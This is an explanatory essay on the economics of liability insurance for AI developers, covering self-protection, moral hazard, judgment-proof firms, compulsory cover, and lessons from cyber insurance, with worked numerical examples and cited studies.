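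Whether the person accepts depends on a trait economists call prudence, or aversion to downside risk. A prudent person finds a gamble harder to bear when poor than when rich, and would turn this offer down. The logarithmic buyer is prudent, and without insurance would still refuse at a price of 29 rather than 30, although prevention would then raise the average outcome. With full cover at a fair, risk-based premium, the same buyer would accept, because paying 29 for prevention would cut the premium by 30. This is the complementarity that Ehrlich and Becker had in mind, and it arises here because the loss is very likely.

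Briys and Schlesinger showed in 1990 that when self-protection leaves the average outcome unchanged, it spreads out the possible outcomes at low levels of wealth and draws them together at high levels, so it is neither clearly safer nor clearly riskier than doing nothing. Self-insurance on the same terms always draws outcomes together, which is why risk-averse people reliably want more of it.

Peter credits Jullien and colleagues (1999) with showing that a more risk-averse person spends more on self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is below some threshold. This rule is hard to use because the threshold depends on the preferences of the two people being compared, and the probability depends on how much one of them has already chosen to spend. Sweeney and Beard proved in 1992 that, for any two people with different preferences, the first would spend more on some protective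 measure and the second would spend more on another.

People often pay for prevention long before it has any effect. Menegatti (2009) found that prudence could then encourage self-protection, because the spending no longer reduces the money available when the loss occurs. Peter (2017) showed that the older results return once people can also save, because a prudent person saves for a possible loss instead of spending on prevention. Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, used a different way of comparing attitudes to risk over time and found that, with or without saving, a more risk-averse person spends more on preventing a loss if the loss is unlikely enough.

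The period over which one measures the probability also matters. Peter calculates that an American home has roughly a 1% chance of a burglary each year but almost a 14% chance over the 15-year life of an alarm system. Similarly, a security upgrade that lasts for years might belong near the top of the table if an AI company has to recover the cost within a year, but much further down if the company considers the upgrade's whole life.

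Laboratory experiments only partly support the theory. Peter reports that Krieger and Mayrhofer (2017) found that prudent people spent less on self-protection, as expected, while risk aversion made no difference. Lambregts and colleagues (2021) also found that prudent people spent less, but in their experiment risk-averse people spent more, especially when the probability of loss was below one half. Peter considers the shortage of evidence from outside the laboratory the biggest weakness of this literature, and says that researchers know little about corporate spending on loss prevention, among other things.

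### Rare catastrophes

For any one company, the annual probability of the worst AI accidents is presumably well below 17%. At probabilities that low, the theory implies that a risk-averse company that can pay for the whole loss will do less to prevent such an accident with insurance than without it, even if the insurer observes every precaution and prices it perfectly.

Suppose a safety programme would cut the probability of the $90 million loss from 10% to 5%. The uninsured company would pay up to about $6.4 million for it. With full cover, the company would pay no more than $4.5 million, the saving on its premium. If the programme costs $5 million, only the uninsured company would buy it.

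If the $90 million is the whole harm, the insured company is right to refuse the programme, which costs $5 million and prevents $4.5 million of expected harm. The uninsured company buys it because it fears being left with $10 million, and insurance deals with that fear more cheaply. Moral hazard would mean a fall in prevention below the efficient level, so the fall here is not a sign of it.

The conclusion changes if the company pays for only part of the harm. Suppose courts would award $90 million for an accident that does $180 million of damage. The programme now prevents $9 million of expected harm, well above its $5 million cost. The uninsured company still buys it and the insured company still refuses, even though the premium accurately reflects the claims the insurer expects to pay. The uninsured company's fear of ruin makes up for the weakness of the law, and insurance removes that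 fear. This case may be important for AI because many victims are unlikely to be fully compensated.

A related problem arises when one company's precautions also protect others, as when a developer finds and shares a fix for a weakness that many models have in common. Peter describes work by Hofmann and Rothschild (2019), who find that buyers in competitive insurance markets with such benefits always take out too much insurance and invest too little in self-protection. A competitive insurer has no reason to give a discount for precautions that reduce its rivals' claims.

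None of this matters to a risk-neutral company. It values a one-percentage-point cut in the probability of a $90 million loss at $900,000, whether it has no insurance or full cover at a fair, risk-based premium. If Trout is right that large firms are usually close to risk-neutral, such premiums at best preserve the incentive that liability already gives the biggest developers. They could do more for a company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, because without insurance such a company spends too little on prevention.

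### Removing a risk altogether

The examples so far concern small or partial cuts in probability. Withholding a dangerous capability can remove a risk completely, and full cover at a fair premium then reduces what a company would give up to do so, however likely the loss was. The uninsured company in the example would give up as much as $2.3 million of profit to remove a 1% chance of the loss, and about $68 million to remove a 50% chance. With that cover, it would give up $0.9 million and $45 million.

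Insurance therefore makes this company less willing to withhold the capability even at a 50% risk, where insurance made a one-point cut more attractive. For an uninsured company facing a large risk, removing the first few points is worth little because it will probably suffer the loss anyway, while removing the last few is worth a great deal because the company is then safe.

Voluntary insurance against the harm from a capability can never make a profit-seeking company more willing to withhold that capability, however accurate the premium. The company buys a policy only if it makes releasing the capability more attractive. If the company withholds the capability, there is nothing to insure, so the policy adds nothing to that option. This argument does not apply if the law requires the company to insure. Nor does it apply if the insurer refuses to cover the company's other risks until it withholds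 the capability, because withholding then brings a benefit of its own.

### When the insurer cannot see the effort

All the results in which insurance encourages prevention depend on a premium that responds to what the buyer does. Ehrlich and Yin thought such a premium unlikely in standard American health policies, which charge everyone in a community on the same basis (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*). Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analyses separately the cases in which the insurer does and does not observe the buyer's care. An insurer that does not observe care can still give the buyer a reason to be careful by covering only part of the loss.

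Suppose the programme that halves the probability of a loss from 10% to 5% costs $2 million. It is worthwhile, since it reduces the expected loss by $4.5 million. The next table compares four arrangements, all at fair premiums. The last column gives the certain wealth that the company would consider just as good as each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Does the company run the programme? | Loss it bears itself | Equivalent certain wealth |
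|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Yes | $90 million | $86.5 million |
| Full cover, insurer sees the programme | Yes | $0 | $93.5 million |
| Full cover, insurer does not see it | No | $0 | $91.0 million |
| 62% cover, insurer does not see it | Yes | About $34 million | $93.1 million |

If the company has full cover and the insurer can't check whether it runs the programme, the insurer has to assume it won't, and charges $9 million instead of $4.5 million. The company would be better off if it could promise to run the programme, but the insurer has no reason to believe it. Partial cover makes the promise credible, because if the insurer pays no more than about 62% of the loss, the company still has enough at stake to run the programme. The insurer can then charge for a 5% risk. The company is still $0.4 million worse off than if the insurer could check, because it has to carry a risk that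 the insurer could have carried more cheaply.

Partial cover becomes a worse bargain as prevention becomes more expensive. If the programme cost $4 million, it would still be worth running with full cover, provided the insurer could observe it. If the insurer couldn't, it would have to limit cover to about 35% of the loss to give the company enough reason to run the programme. That would leave the company with the equivalent of $90.0 million, less than the $91.0 million it gets from full cover and no programme. The best available policy would then be to insure the whole loss and give up on prevention.

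So a modest rise in the cost of a precaution can change the best policy from 62% cover with prevention to full cover without it. In *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988), Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz showed that such jumps are a general feature of these markets. When insurers change the terms of a policy, effort may change abruptly, and not always in the same direction. If an insurer slightly raises a developer's share of the loss, the developer may not change its behaviour, but a further small rise may change it a lot.

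Partial cover also works only if the insurer knows what other insurance the buyer has. A company with 62% cover could buy the other 38% from a second insurer. It would then have no reason to run the programme, and both insurers would have charged too little. When insurers can't observe a buyer's effort to prevent losses, a government that knows no more than they do may still be able to improve on the market. Economists used to believe it couldn't. Arnott and Stiglitz traced that belief to models with a single consumer good, a simple production technology and insurers who could observe a person's total cover, and showed that it doesn't hold if any one of these assumptions is relaxed.

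Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, pointed out that physicians typically had almost complete liability cover, although the theory predicts that they should pay part of each claim. She explained this by the malpractice insurer's second role, which is to defend the physician in court. Neither side can observe the other's effort. Having the physician pay part of the damages encourages care, but it also gives the insurer less to gain from winning, so the insurer will put less effort into the defence. AI developers may want nearly complete cover for the same reason, because many claims against them will depend on a disputed question of what caused the harm.

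## Developers that could not pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it might cause. Ehrlich and Becker's model leaves this case out because its buyer always bears the whole of an uninsured loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when the loss falls on others and the injurer cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since $30,000 is all they can lose. Such people take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. Liability insurance can correct both errors, because an insurer that must cover the full $100,000 bases its premium on that amount.

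This is a second way insurance can encourage prevention, and it works even when the company is risk-neutral and the accident is very unlikely. The one Ehrlich and Becker describe depends on the buyer's risk aversion and is weakest for rare losses.

### A $5 billion company and a $20 billion accident

Suppose a risk-neutral developer has $5 billion in assets and is strictly liable for an accident that would cause $20 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $80 million a year would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. This would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, for a net benefit to society of $120 million. The table shows the measure's value to the developer.

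| Insurance | Yearly gain to the developer from the measure | Does it pay the $80 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| $2 billion of cover, risk-based premium | $70 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover, risk-based premium | $200 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover, fixed premium | $0 | No |

Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so a measure that lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point saves it an expected $50 million. With full cover at a fair, risk-based premium, the measure cuts the premium from $400 million to $200 million, and the developer gains as much as society does. With full cover at a fixed premium, the developer gains nothing from the measure, so it has less incentive to take it than it would without insurance.

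The $2 billion policy helps a little. An accident would cost the insurer $2 billion and the developer everything it has, so the measure saves $20 million in premium and $50 million in expected losses. The developer would need $3 billion of cover before it paid for this measure, and more for less cost-effective measures that are still worthwhile. A low policy limit preserves a solvent company's incentive to take care, but here nobody pays for most of the harm above the limit, so the incentive stays too weak.

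Insurance also affects whether the developer releases the model. Suppose a release would earn $250 million a year before these costs. Even with the measure, the release would cost society $280 million a year ($80 million for the measure and $200 million in expected harm), so the developer should hold the model back. Uninsured, it faces an expected loss of only $100 million and releases the model without the measure. If it had to carry full cover at a risk-based premium, it would face the whole $280 million and hold the model back. A fixed premium of $400 million would also prevent this release, but it would prevent the release of a model that earned $300 million too, even though that model would be worth releasing with the measure.

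Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets that must carry $1 billion of liability insurance for a nuclear plant. The utility would build the plant only if the plant's savings justified the expected accidents. But if the insurer could not tell how well the utility trained its operators, the utility might train them less than it would if its own $200 million were at risk.

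### When a company with limited assets takes care anyway

A negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes due care isn't liable at all. Suppose a court would find the developer negligent without the safety measure and not negligent with it. Without the measure, the developer would expect to lose $100 million a year (2% of $5 billion). The measure costs $80 million, so the developer adopts it. Any developer with more than $4 billion would do the same, whereas under strict liability it would need about $8 billion.

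As with solvent companies, though, a negligence rule encourages only precautions that a court can check. It also gives a careful developer no reason to hold back a model that does more harm than good.

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found that a company has a different reason to take care, because it pays for precautions with money that it might lose anyway. If the developer spends $80 million on the measure and the accident still happens, the money it spent would otherwise have gone to the victims. At a 1% probability of an accident, this lowers the measure's expected cost to the developer only to $79.2 million. But if the measure cut the probability from 50% to 49%, its expected cost would be $40.8 million, less than the $50 million gain, and the developer would pay for it.

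A company that might go bankrupt can even take too much care. If the accident in the 50% case did only $6 billion of harm, the measure would cost $80 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm. The developer would still adopt it because the victims would bear part of the cost. Trout concludes that this effect does little to offset judgment-proofness for catastrophic risks because their probabilities are so low.

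MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability induces more care than negligence when care costs money. Shavell found the reverse for care that takes only effort. In the example here negligence still does better, so neither ranking holds in every case.

### Why judgment-proof companies do not buy cover

Without the safety measure, full cover at a fair price costs the developer $400 million a year. The developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, so three quarters of the premium would cover harm it would never have paid for. A risk-neutral developer therefore buys no insurance.

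In Shavell's model, a risk-averse company buys liability insurance only if its assets are above a certain level. Above that level, it buys full cover if the insurer can observe how much care it takes. Small policies don't help a developer that couldn't pay the full liability. If it had $5 billion and faced a $20 billion liability, the first $15 billion of cover would go entirely to the victims and still leave it with nothing after an accident. A company that values a dollar about 1.4 times as much when its wealth is halved, and faces a fixed 2% risk of a $20 billion liability, would buy full cover only if it had more than about $10 billion. If the insurer cannot observe care, the level is higher because the available policies are less attractive.

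Judgment-proof companies buy liability insurance because most claims are for sums they could pay. Shavell notes that when losses vary in size, a company may sensibly buy some cover but less than the most it could owe. A developer can therefore be well insured against ordinary lawsuits but have no cover for most of the losses from a catastrophe. Developers will usually close that gap only if the law requires it.

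### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

The law could require risky companies to insure, or it could bar them from an activity unless they have enough assets of their own. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these rules for risk-neutral people who differ in wealth and in how much they gain from a dangerous activity. Under the insurance rule, a person's assets and cover must together reach a set sum, as in most of the statutes Shavell examined.

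If insurers can observe how much care developers take, the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset requirement. A rule that developers must hold $20 billion would shut out the company in the example, even though it might easily afford a $200 million premium. A risk-based premium also gives developers a new reason to take care, whereas an asset requirement makes the developers it admits no more careful than before.

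If insurers cannot observe care, either a minimum-asset requirement or an insurance requirement can be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. People with assets of 50 take care, because it saves them 2.50. People with assets of 20 do not, because it would save them only 1. Requiring assets of 50 keeps out the people with 20. An insurance requirement high enough to keep them out would also force the people with 50 to buy cover, and after paying the premium they would have too little left to lose for care to be worthwhile.

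This last effect differs from ordinary moral hazard. The people with 50 would lose everything in an accident with or without the policy, but they have less to lose once they have paid the premium. The effect is tiny for rare accidents. If the AI developer bought $2 billion of cover at a fixed premium of $40 million, the safety measure would be worth $49.6 million to it instead of $50 million.

Shavell adds that compulsory insurance is less likely to shut out a worthwhile business than a worthwhile driver, because a firm can often borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium. He also argues that requiring insurance tends to do more harm than good when the victims are the firm's own customers, because they already take the risk into account when they decide what to buy.

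Care changes the probability of an accident in Shavell's model, but in Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (2019) it changes the size of the harm, which makes it self-insurance. The judgment-proof problem is then more severe. Suppose the probability stays at 2%, and spending $80 million a year on containment would reduce the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion. Expected harm again falls by $200 million, but the developer with $5 billion spends nothing on containment, because an accident would take everything it has either way. It would have paid up to $50 million to halve the probability.

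A company may forgo containment even if it could pay for the harm from a contained accident. A company with $12 billion would face an expected loss of $240 million without containment. With containment, it would face $280 million, made up of $200 million in expected liability and the $80 million cost of containment, so it would rather risk the larger accident and bankruptcy. Only a company with at least $14 billion would pay for containment.

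Kim and Koh therefore find that it can be best to ban every company that would take no care, which may mean requiring companies to hold assets worth more than the harm a careful company would cause. In Shavell's model, by contrast, the best asset requirement is always below the harm, because a company that could pay for almost all of the harm is almost as careful as one that could pay for all of it. An insurance requirement also has to be high enough to make companies take care. In the containment example, assets and insurance cover totalling $10 billion would discourage some companies from operating but would not induce any of them to contain an accident.

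Trout reads the two papers as giving conflicting advice: asset requirements are perhaps better when a company mainly controls the probability of harm, and insurance is better when it mainly controls the size. The papers disagree less than this suggests, because Kim and Koh's model has no moral hazard (the probability of harm and the price of insurance are both fixed), and Shavell also prefers insurance when there is no moral hazard. Neither paper shows that insurance is better for limiting the size of the harm when an insurer cannot see how well a company has prepared for an accident.

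Insurance could also start only once the company's own assets have run out. Trout reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil prefers this arrangement for AI developers, to minimise moral hazard. In the first example, the developer would lose its $5 billion and the insurer would pay the other $15 billion. The safety measure would be worth the full $200 million to the developer if the insurer could observe it. If the insurer could not, the measure would still be worth about $47 million, compared with nothing under ordinary full cover at a fixed premium.

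Seshimo (2024), in *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves*, finds that when this insurance is compulsory, companies raise money from shareholders until their reserves cover the greatest liability they expect, so they are no longer judgment-proof. This seems more realistic for a chemical plant than for an AI developer whose worst accident has no obvious upper limit.

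### Which AI developers are judgment-proof?

Trout asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability, because no company seems able to combine commercial insurance policies to cover more than that. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout judged that the big technology companies would easily survive it but many startups would not. The startups were losing money, and their main assets were algorithms, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and employees, who can leave.

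Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since Trout put its value at about $60 billion and thought a $20 billion liability could bankrupt it unless investors rescued it. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the filing covers the first half of the year, when operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has $131 billion on hand, more than six times the liability Trout considered.

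| Developer | Latest figures | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each (mid-2025) | Yes |
| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand (October 2026) | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | SpaceX valued at $1.77 trillion (June 2026) | Very probably |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with an estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear on these figures |
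| Mistral | Valued at about $6 billion (mid-2025) | No |
| Cohere | Annualised revenue of about $100 million (mid-2025) | Probably not |

OpenAI's figures predate much of the industry's growth, so it may well pass now. The judgment-proof problem at $20 billion therefore mostly affects smaller developers, and deployers such as PocketOS that have far fewer assets than the companies whose models they use. Large companies could also make themselves judgment-proof by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with little money. Shavell observes that some companies can shield assets this way, and that the law can respond by making parent companies or lenders liable too.

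Victims might receive less than a developer's cash on hand, because suppliers could compete with them for the money in a bankruptcy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The owners, however, can lose more than the company's cash. Nolan cites reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and its shareholders could lose most of that in a bankruptcy. The fear of losing future profits encourages care even if victims never collect them. The protection this gives depends on how much of the valuation would survive the accident, and a disaster that turned customers against AI could destroy much of it before any court ruled.

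Weil treats judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the AI industry. Trout did too in earlier work, but now thinks other distortions are at least as important, including the race for market share and the weak reward for safety research that competitors can copy. The simple model also ignores everything a company values besides its current assets. For instance, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of its shareholders.

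In support of this view, Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. That may be right, but it is an argument about asset requirements, not premiums. If a company's premium falls by $200 million a year when it adopts a safety measure, the saving appears in every year's accounts, whether or not anyone is thinking about a rare disaster. Evidence from other industries, including Judson Boomhower's study of oil wells, also suggests that judgment-proofness matters.

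The answer depends heavily on the size of the accident. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers might cover it, but the harm could be much greater. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If an accident would cause $1 trillion of harm, a measure that cut its probability by one percentage point would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. A company with only $131 billion to lose would gain $1.31 billion from the measure, and $20 billion of cover at a risk-based premium would raise that to $1.51 billion. At that scale, Weil's diagnosis could apply even to the richest developers, but private insurance would correct very little of the problem.

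## How insurers observe and price precautions

In the examples so far, insurance encouraged prevention only when the premium depended on what the company actually did. A real insurer knows its customers mostly from application forms, occasional inspections and past claims. It can still influence how careful they are, and some methods need much less information than others.

### What each tool needs the insurer to see

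Deductibles and other ways of leaving the customer with part of the loss need the least information, because the insurer has to know only how large the loss was. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, note that a deductible keeps the customer's own money at stake in small losses, a policy limit in large ones, and a percentage share in all of them. Insurers also exclude some claims, such as those for harm the customer intended, and to do so they have to find out what caused the loss.

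An insurer that prices each customer individually can base the premium on past claims or on precautions. Past claims are useful for pricing motorists, who have accidents often enough for an insurer to compare them, but much less useful when accidents are rare. A company with a 1% yearly chance of an accident has about a 90% chance of having none in ten years. For a company that has halved the risk, the chance is about 95%, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two. Trout adds that the link between behaviour and premium breaks down when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos. An insurer that prices by precautions doesn't have to wait for claims, but it has to know whether a precaution is in place and how much it reduces expected claims.

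Inspections can show whether a precaution is in place. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how an operator has built a landfill and disposes of waste, according to *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's Cato Institute summary of their 2012 article. Experts are expensive, so insurers use them mainly for large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

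An insurer that makes a precaution a condition of cover only has to check whether the customer complies. It doesn't have to estimate the precaution's dollar value, though it does need some confidence that the precaution helps. But the condition applies to every customer, however much it costs them. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this uniformity as a weakness of government safety rules. They favour discounts because customers who can take a precaution cheaply will do so, while the others pay the higher premium.

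To refuse cover, an insurer only has to judge that a risk is too high or too obscure. Refusal is powerful where a business can't operate without cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for Iranian cargoes in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying them.

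Insurers often accept the answers on an application as true, then examine them closely if the customer makes a claim, and refuse to pay if an important answer was false. This practice has critics, but Ben-Shahar and Logue defend it because it costs much less than checking everyone in advance. It can also give customers a strong incentive. In the table, a company faces a $10 million loss, and a safeguard would lower the yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The insurer charges $100,000 if the company reports having the safeguard and $200,000 if it doesn't.

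| How the insurer checks | Expected yearly cost to the company of falsely reporting the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Inspects every customer and always finds out | $100,000 |
| Asks a few follow-up questions and finds out 30% of the time | $30,000 |
| Never checks | $0 |
| Checks only after an accident, finds out half the time and refuses to pay | $100,000 |
| Checks only after an accident, always finds out and refuses to pay | $200,000 |

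An insurer with 100 honest customers of this kind would investigate about one accident a year instead of inspecting 100 companies. But the threat of refusing to pay a claim matters little to a company that couldn't pay for the accident anyway. If the policy covers harm to others, a refusal may also leave the victims without compensation.

Most policies also require customers to take reasonable steps to limit a loss after an accident, or forfeit their cover. In principle, this solves the earlier problem that a developer has no reason to contain an accident once the damage has passed its deductible. But to enforce this requirement, the insurer would have to work out what the developer knew at each stage and what it could reasonably have done.

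Insurers can do safety research without knowing anything about a particular customer. They can pool their claims data to learn what causes accidents, and American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. American car insurers have also lobbied for compulsory airbags. A single insurer has little reason to pay for research that also helps its rivals' customers, which is presumably why insurers do so much of this work jointly.

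### Are insurers regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than governments can. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money whenever an accident is prevented, while a government agency that sets a poor standard does not pay for the resulting accidents. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce risk can also undercut its competitors. Insurers have seen many more claims than their customers have, so they may know better how much a precaution helps, though the customer may know better whether it is in place.

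Baker and Swedloff similarly argue that insurers have a reason to give good safety advice. An insurer pays for a covered accident whether its advice was good or bad, while a consultant's client has to prove negligence to recover anything for bad advice.

Among Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples, product liability insurance is probably the most similar to coverage for an AI developer. They report that these insurers collect information on how a manufacturer designs and inspects its products, what dangerous inputs it uses and how much it sells. An insurer with this information knows something about both the manufacturer's level of care and its level of activity.

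Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, are much more sceptical. They argue that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance creates. In their view, a deductible is simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout also reports their argument that after an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium, or the customer may decide that it no longer needs cover. Abraham and Schwarcz do accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

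Evidence from directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, supports the sceptics. Baker and Swedloff describe research by Baker and Sean Griffith on this cover at listed American companies. The insurers said that they tried hard to price by risk, but the differences in price were small compared with the liabilities. They gave no discounts for particular precautions and did not make cover conditional on any. Baker and Griffith argue that this happens because executives choose the policy and shareholders pay for it, so executives can buy cover from insurers who leave them alone. A founder who controls an AI company might well make the same choice.

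Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. A tool can make insured companies more careful than they would be with the same policy and no tool, yet leave them less careful than they would be with no policy. Trout's test uses the second comparison: insurance reduces harm only if the insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. For this to make society better off, companies must have had too little reason to be careful before they insured. If they were already taking the best level of care, the most an insurer could do is restore it. (Trout finished this research before joining an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund it.)

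The developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $20 billion accident illustrates the test. Let *s* be the share of a safety measure's reduction in expected claims that the insurer takes off the premium. With full cover, an $80 million measure that prevents $200 million of expected harm a year lowers the developer's premium by *s* × $200 million. Without insurance, the measure lowers the developer's expected liability by only $50 million, because the developer could pay only a quarter of the damages. Insurance therefore strengthens the incentive if *s* is above 25%, and the insured developer pays for the measure if *s* is at least 40%. As before, even a perfectly accurate premium adds nothing to the incentive of a risk-neutral developer that could pay the whole $20 billion.

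Insurance could still help the richer developer if something other than a shortage of money distorts its choices. The possible distortions Trout names include overconfidence about rare disasters and the expectation of a government rescue. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster may take the risk more seriously than a founder who has bet everything on growth.

### The record of cyber insurance

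Cyber insurance is the best available evidence on how large *s* might be for AI, because its insurers also cover a fast-changing technology and can't easily see how well a customer protects itself. The market grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell residents about breaches of their personal data, which led to lawsuits. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, in the hope that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers.

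*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the cyber insurance market grew but did little for security. Most insurers send customers a long questionnaire rather than testing their systems. They ask, for example, whether the company encrypts its data and has a plan for responding to an attack. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Because the answers reveal so little, most insurers set the premium by revenue and industry. A company that improves its security then pays the same as before, which makes *s* roughly zero.

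Competition helps keep the questionnaires shallow. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and customers press for light assessments, and that insurers who ask for more risk losing business. Even a well-designed discount might have little effect. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a policy with a $10 million limit would cost $5,000 to $50,000 a year. A 20% discount would save at most $10,000 a year, which would cover little of the cost of security staff.

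Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it, exposed how little insurers knew. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, a surge of claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which insurers had failed to foresee, and points out that the ratio of claims to premiums has since returned to its earlier level. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019.

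Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced their risks well in total, even if not customer by customer. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. That figure makes their pricing look somewhat better than it was, because property insurers faced much of the NotPetya losses, including a $1.4 billion claim from the drug company Merck. Cyber insurance has still been mostly profitable, but an insurer can make money from a group of customers without knowing which of them are careful.

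Cover for ransom payments creates a further problem because it can change criminals' behaviour. Security firms report that attackers look for a victim's insurance policy before deciding how much to demand. Trout compares this to kidnap insurance, which could make a person a more attractive target. Kidnap insurers have worked hard to limit this effect, and researchers think they can do so partly because there are few of them. Cyber insurers have found it harder to coordinate.

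Lawyers have often kept insurers from learning from cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers commonly run a company's response to a breach because American law can keep communications with them, and with the investigators they hire, out of court. To protect this secrecy, they often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly not to write a final report. Insurers almost never receive anything in writing. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers their slides but would not let them take a copy or a photograph.

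Insurers tolerated this partly because they would have to pay for any lawsuit the documents helped a victim win. They also feared losing customers, and one insurer admitted that most of the industry wouldn't know how to read a forensic report. Another underwriter, whose company had lost heavily to ransomware in 2020, rebuilt its approach from personal understanding "and not from real data". Some lawyers withheld documents because the insurer might use them to refuse a claim. If they succeed, policyholders have less reason to fear a refusal, which is their main reason to answer a questionnaire honestly. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, when a few insurers had begun to demand reports before paying.

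The best counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that insurers now agree on requiring both it and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the big cloud providers, instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

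It is unclear how much of this is due to insurers, since companies had their own reasons to want something better than passwords. Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that a company can adopt multi-factor authentication and forget to switch it on for some old accounts, though a scan might find that kind of gap. Overall, cyber insurers seem to have done badly at rewarding security with lower premiums and somewhat better at requiring a few basic precautions.

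### When lower liability does not mean less harm

A liability insurer loses money on claims, and it can reduce claims without preventing any harm. Its expected payment is the probability of an accident times the harm times the share that victims recover. If a $10 million accident has a 2% chance of happening each year and victims would recover 80% of their losses, the insurer expects to pay $160,000 a year. It could halve that amount by paying for either a safeguard that halves the probability or lawyers who halve the share that victims recover.

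| Measure | Cost | Fall in expected claims | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard alone | $50,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawyers alone | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Safeguard, once the lawyers are in place | $50,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The insurer prefers the lawyers to the safeguard because they are cheaper. Once it has hired them, the safeguard would cost more than it saves in claims, so the insurer loses interest in it. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. It happened in cyber insurance and in insurance against employment lawsuits, where insurers mostly coached employers to avoid being sued.

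A customer may not want written safety advice from its insurer, because advice it ignores can be damaging evidence later. Baker and Swedloff retell a story about a directors' and officers' insurer that prepared detailed safety recommendations for a customer. The customer sent them back because it did not want them in its files.

Negligence rules make the problem worse, because courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. An insurer then has reason to bring careless customers up to that practice but less reason to improve the practice itself. If one insurer covered the whole industry, it might resist a new safety technique that would raise the standard for all its customers. Trout expects insurers to put more of their effort into preventing harm under strict liability, because it leaves less to argue about in court.

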